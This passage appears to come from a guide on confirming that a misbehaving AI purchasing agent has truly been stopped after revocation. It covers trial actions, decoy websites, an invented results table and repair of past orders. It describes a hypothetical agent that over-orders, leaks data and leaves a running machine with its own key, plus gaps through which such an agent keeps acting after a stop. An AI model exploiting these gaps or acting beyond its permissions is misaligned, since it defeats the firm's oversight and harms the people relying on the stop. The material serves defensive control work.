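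1. **Define what would count as success.** Before testing, the tester lists the systems, the actions and the observation period. "The agent has stopped" is too vague. "No payment or email using the agent's credentials takes effect before noon tomorrow" is something the firm can check.
2. **Choose harmless trial actions that leave evidence.** An email to the firm's own test address is a good choice, as is a $1 payment to an account the firm owns.
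3. **Check that each action works before the stop.** Otherwise, a later failure might only mean that the test was badly designed. In an emergency, the tester can rely on results from the last rehearsal.
4. **Repeat the actions with the old credentials.** Some of these attempts should come from another network, in case the stop blocked only the firm's own server. If nobody has a secure copy of a credential, the tester can only look for effects and record that the credential itself was not tested.
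5. **Try the same actions with a valid credential.** If these fail too, the vendor may have an outage, and the agent's access could return when the outage ends.
6. **Look for the effect.** The tester checks the inbox or account statement, whatever response the vendor sent.
7. **Keep checking until the period ends.** The period should cover the longest known delay and the next run of every scheduled job. A daily order needs at least a day, and a monthly one needs a month.
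8. **Record what remains unknown.** Each entry should include the missing evidence, who could provide it and when the firm will ask again.

When a vendor has many servers, one refused request is weak evidence that the agent can no longer act. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, a single call had about a 50% chance of reaching a gateway that refused it. If one of a vendor's eight servers missed the revocation and the vendor distributed requests at random, the firm would need 23 trial actions for a 95% chance of finding that server. If the vendor always sent the firm's requests to the same server, repeating the test wouldn't help.

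A rehearsal can also use a version of Santos-Grueiro's method to test whether the stop halts work already in progress. Before the stop, the practice agent schedules an email to the firm's own address for two hours later. Staff then carry out the stop as usual. If the email arrives, the firm has found a gap that a test of the original token would have missed.

The tester should also check the agent's registration. South warns that ending a compromised agent's session may leave its identity and trust relationships in place as a dormant threat. To retire the agent permanently, the firm needs to remove these as well.

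The firm can set up a decoy in advance for systems it can't inspect. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes October 2026 guidance that suggests using "canaries" to detect agents with access they shouldn't have. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.) The guidance is mainly for organizations that train and test highly capable agents, but The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that it can also apply to companies that deploy them. The purchasing firm could create a website for an imaginary supplier and ask the research agent to check the prices there every day. If the visits continue after the stop, the research agent is still working on that task.

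### The purchasing agent's results

Suppose the tester starts checking each system once its expected delay has passed and continues until noon the next day. The results below are invented.

| System | Trial with the old permission | Work already in progress | Result at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Test messages refused; none arrive | No messages waiting to go out | No new effect found |
| Customer database | Request for an imaginary customer's record refused | No exports still running | No new effect found |
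| Payment card | $1 payment refused | One $940 payment approved at 09:58 but not yet collected | No new effect found; $940 payment still to settle |
| Cloud account | Request to start a small machine refused | A machine the agent started at 09:40 is still running | Still active |
| Ticketing system | Request to create a free test order refused | The 09:00 repeat order did not go out | No new effect found |
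| Research agent | No trial possible | No visits to the decoy website; other tasks unknown | Unknown |

"No new effect found" is a weaker result than "quiescent" because it covers only the actions and period tested, and the vendors haven't accounted for all the work they accepted.

The cloud account passed its trial, but the machine the agent had started earlier was still running a program with its own key to a supplier's catalog. The firm had listed the agent's permissions but not the machines it had created. Staff should shut down the machine, cancel the key and start a new observation period for both the cloud account and the catalog.

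Under Zhu and Wang's definition, the $940 payment's approval at 09:58 and its collection on Thursday are parts of the same action, so the collection doesn't count as a new effect. But the firm still needs the card company's record of exactly what it approved and when. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, requires each reservation to end in either one effect or certified evidence that there was none. The firm's spending counter already follows a similar rule, so the $940 stays reserved for now.

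A visit to the decoy could have shown that the research agent was still active, but the lack of visits doesn't show that it has stopped, because it may have dropped that task and kept others. The tester's entry might read: "Company A reported at 14:00 that it had revoked the permission, but it has not sent a list of remaining tasks. Company B has not answered about the price checker. The office manager will phone both on Friday."

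After staff deal with the cloud machine, the firm could report that it found no new effects in five systems and doesn't know whether there were any in the sixth. It shouldn't leave the research agent off the list to make the result look complete. The result also becomes less useful over time. Lu recommends checking again after any relevant change to a system's configuration, and the firm should also check again if a vendor restores a backup that might contain the old permission.

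### Repairing what the agent has already done

Confirming that the purchasing agent can no longer act doesn't undo its orders for the extra 360 monitors. Zhu and Wang treat undoing past effects as a separate task with its own authorization. Because the agent's credentials no longer work, the office manager or another program needs permission to cancel orders and request refunds.

The firm can first use the receipts and logs from the stop to list every effect that needs attention. It may be able to return the monitors for a fee. It can send a correction to any supplier that received a mistaken email. If the agent disclosed a customer's order history, the firm can ask the recipient to delete it but can't verify that nobody kept a copy. Staff should also check notes that the purchasing agent left in shared files, because the travel agent might still follow them.

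Repairs shouldn't wait for the final test result, because the supplier may ship the monitors tomorrow. But staff should check the orders again after the observation period, because a program that was still running could have placed the same order again after the office manager cancelled the first.

The firm may also owe money for orders placed after the stop with suppliers that haven't yet heard about it. Blycha and colleagues propose recording when the notice reaches each company and agreeing by contract who pays for losses before then. The firm can do this without their registry by sending each supplier a notice that requires a reply and keeping the replies with the test results. If a supplier doesn't reply, staff should phone before it ships anything else.
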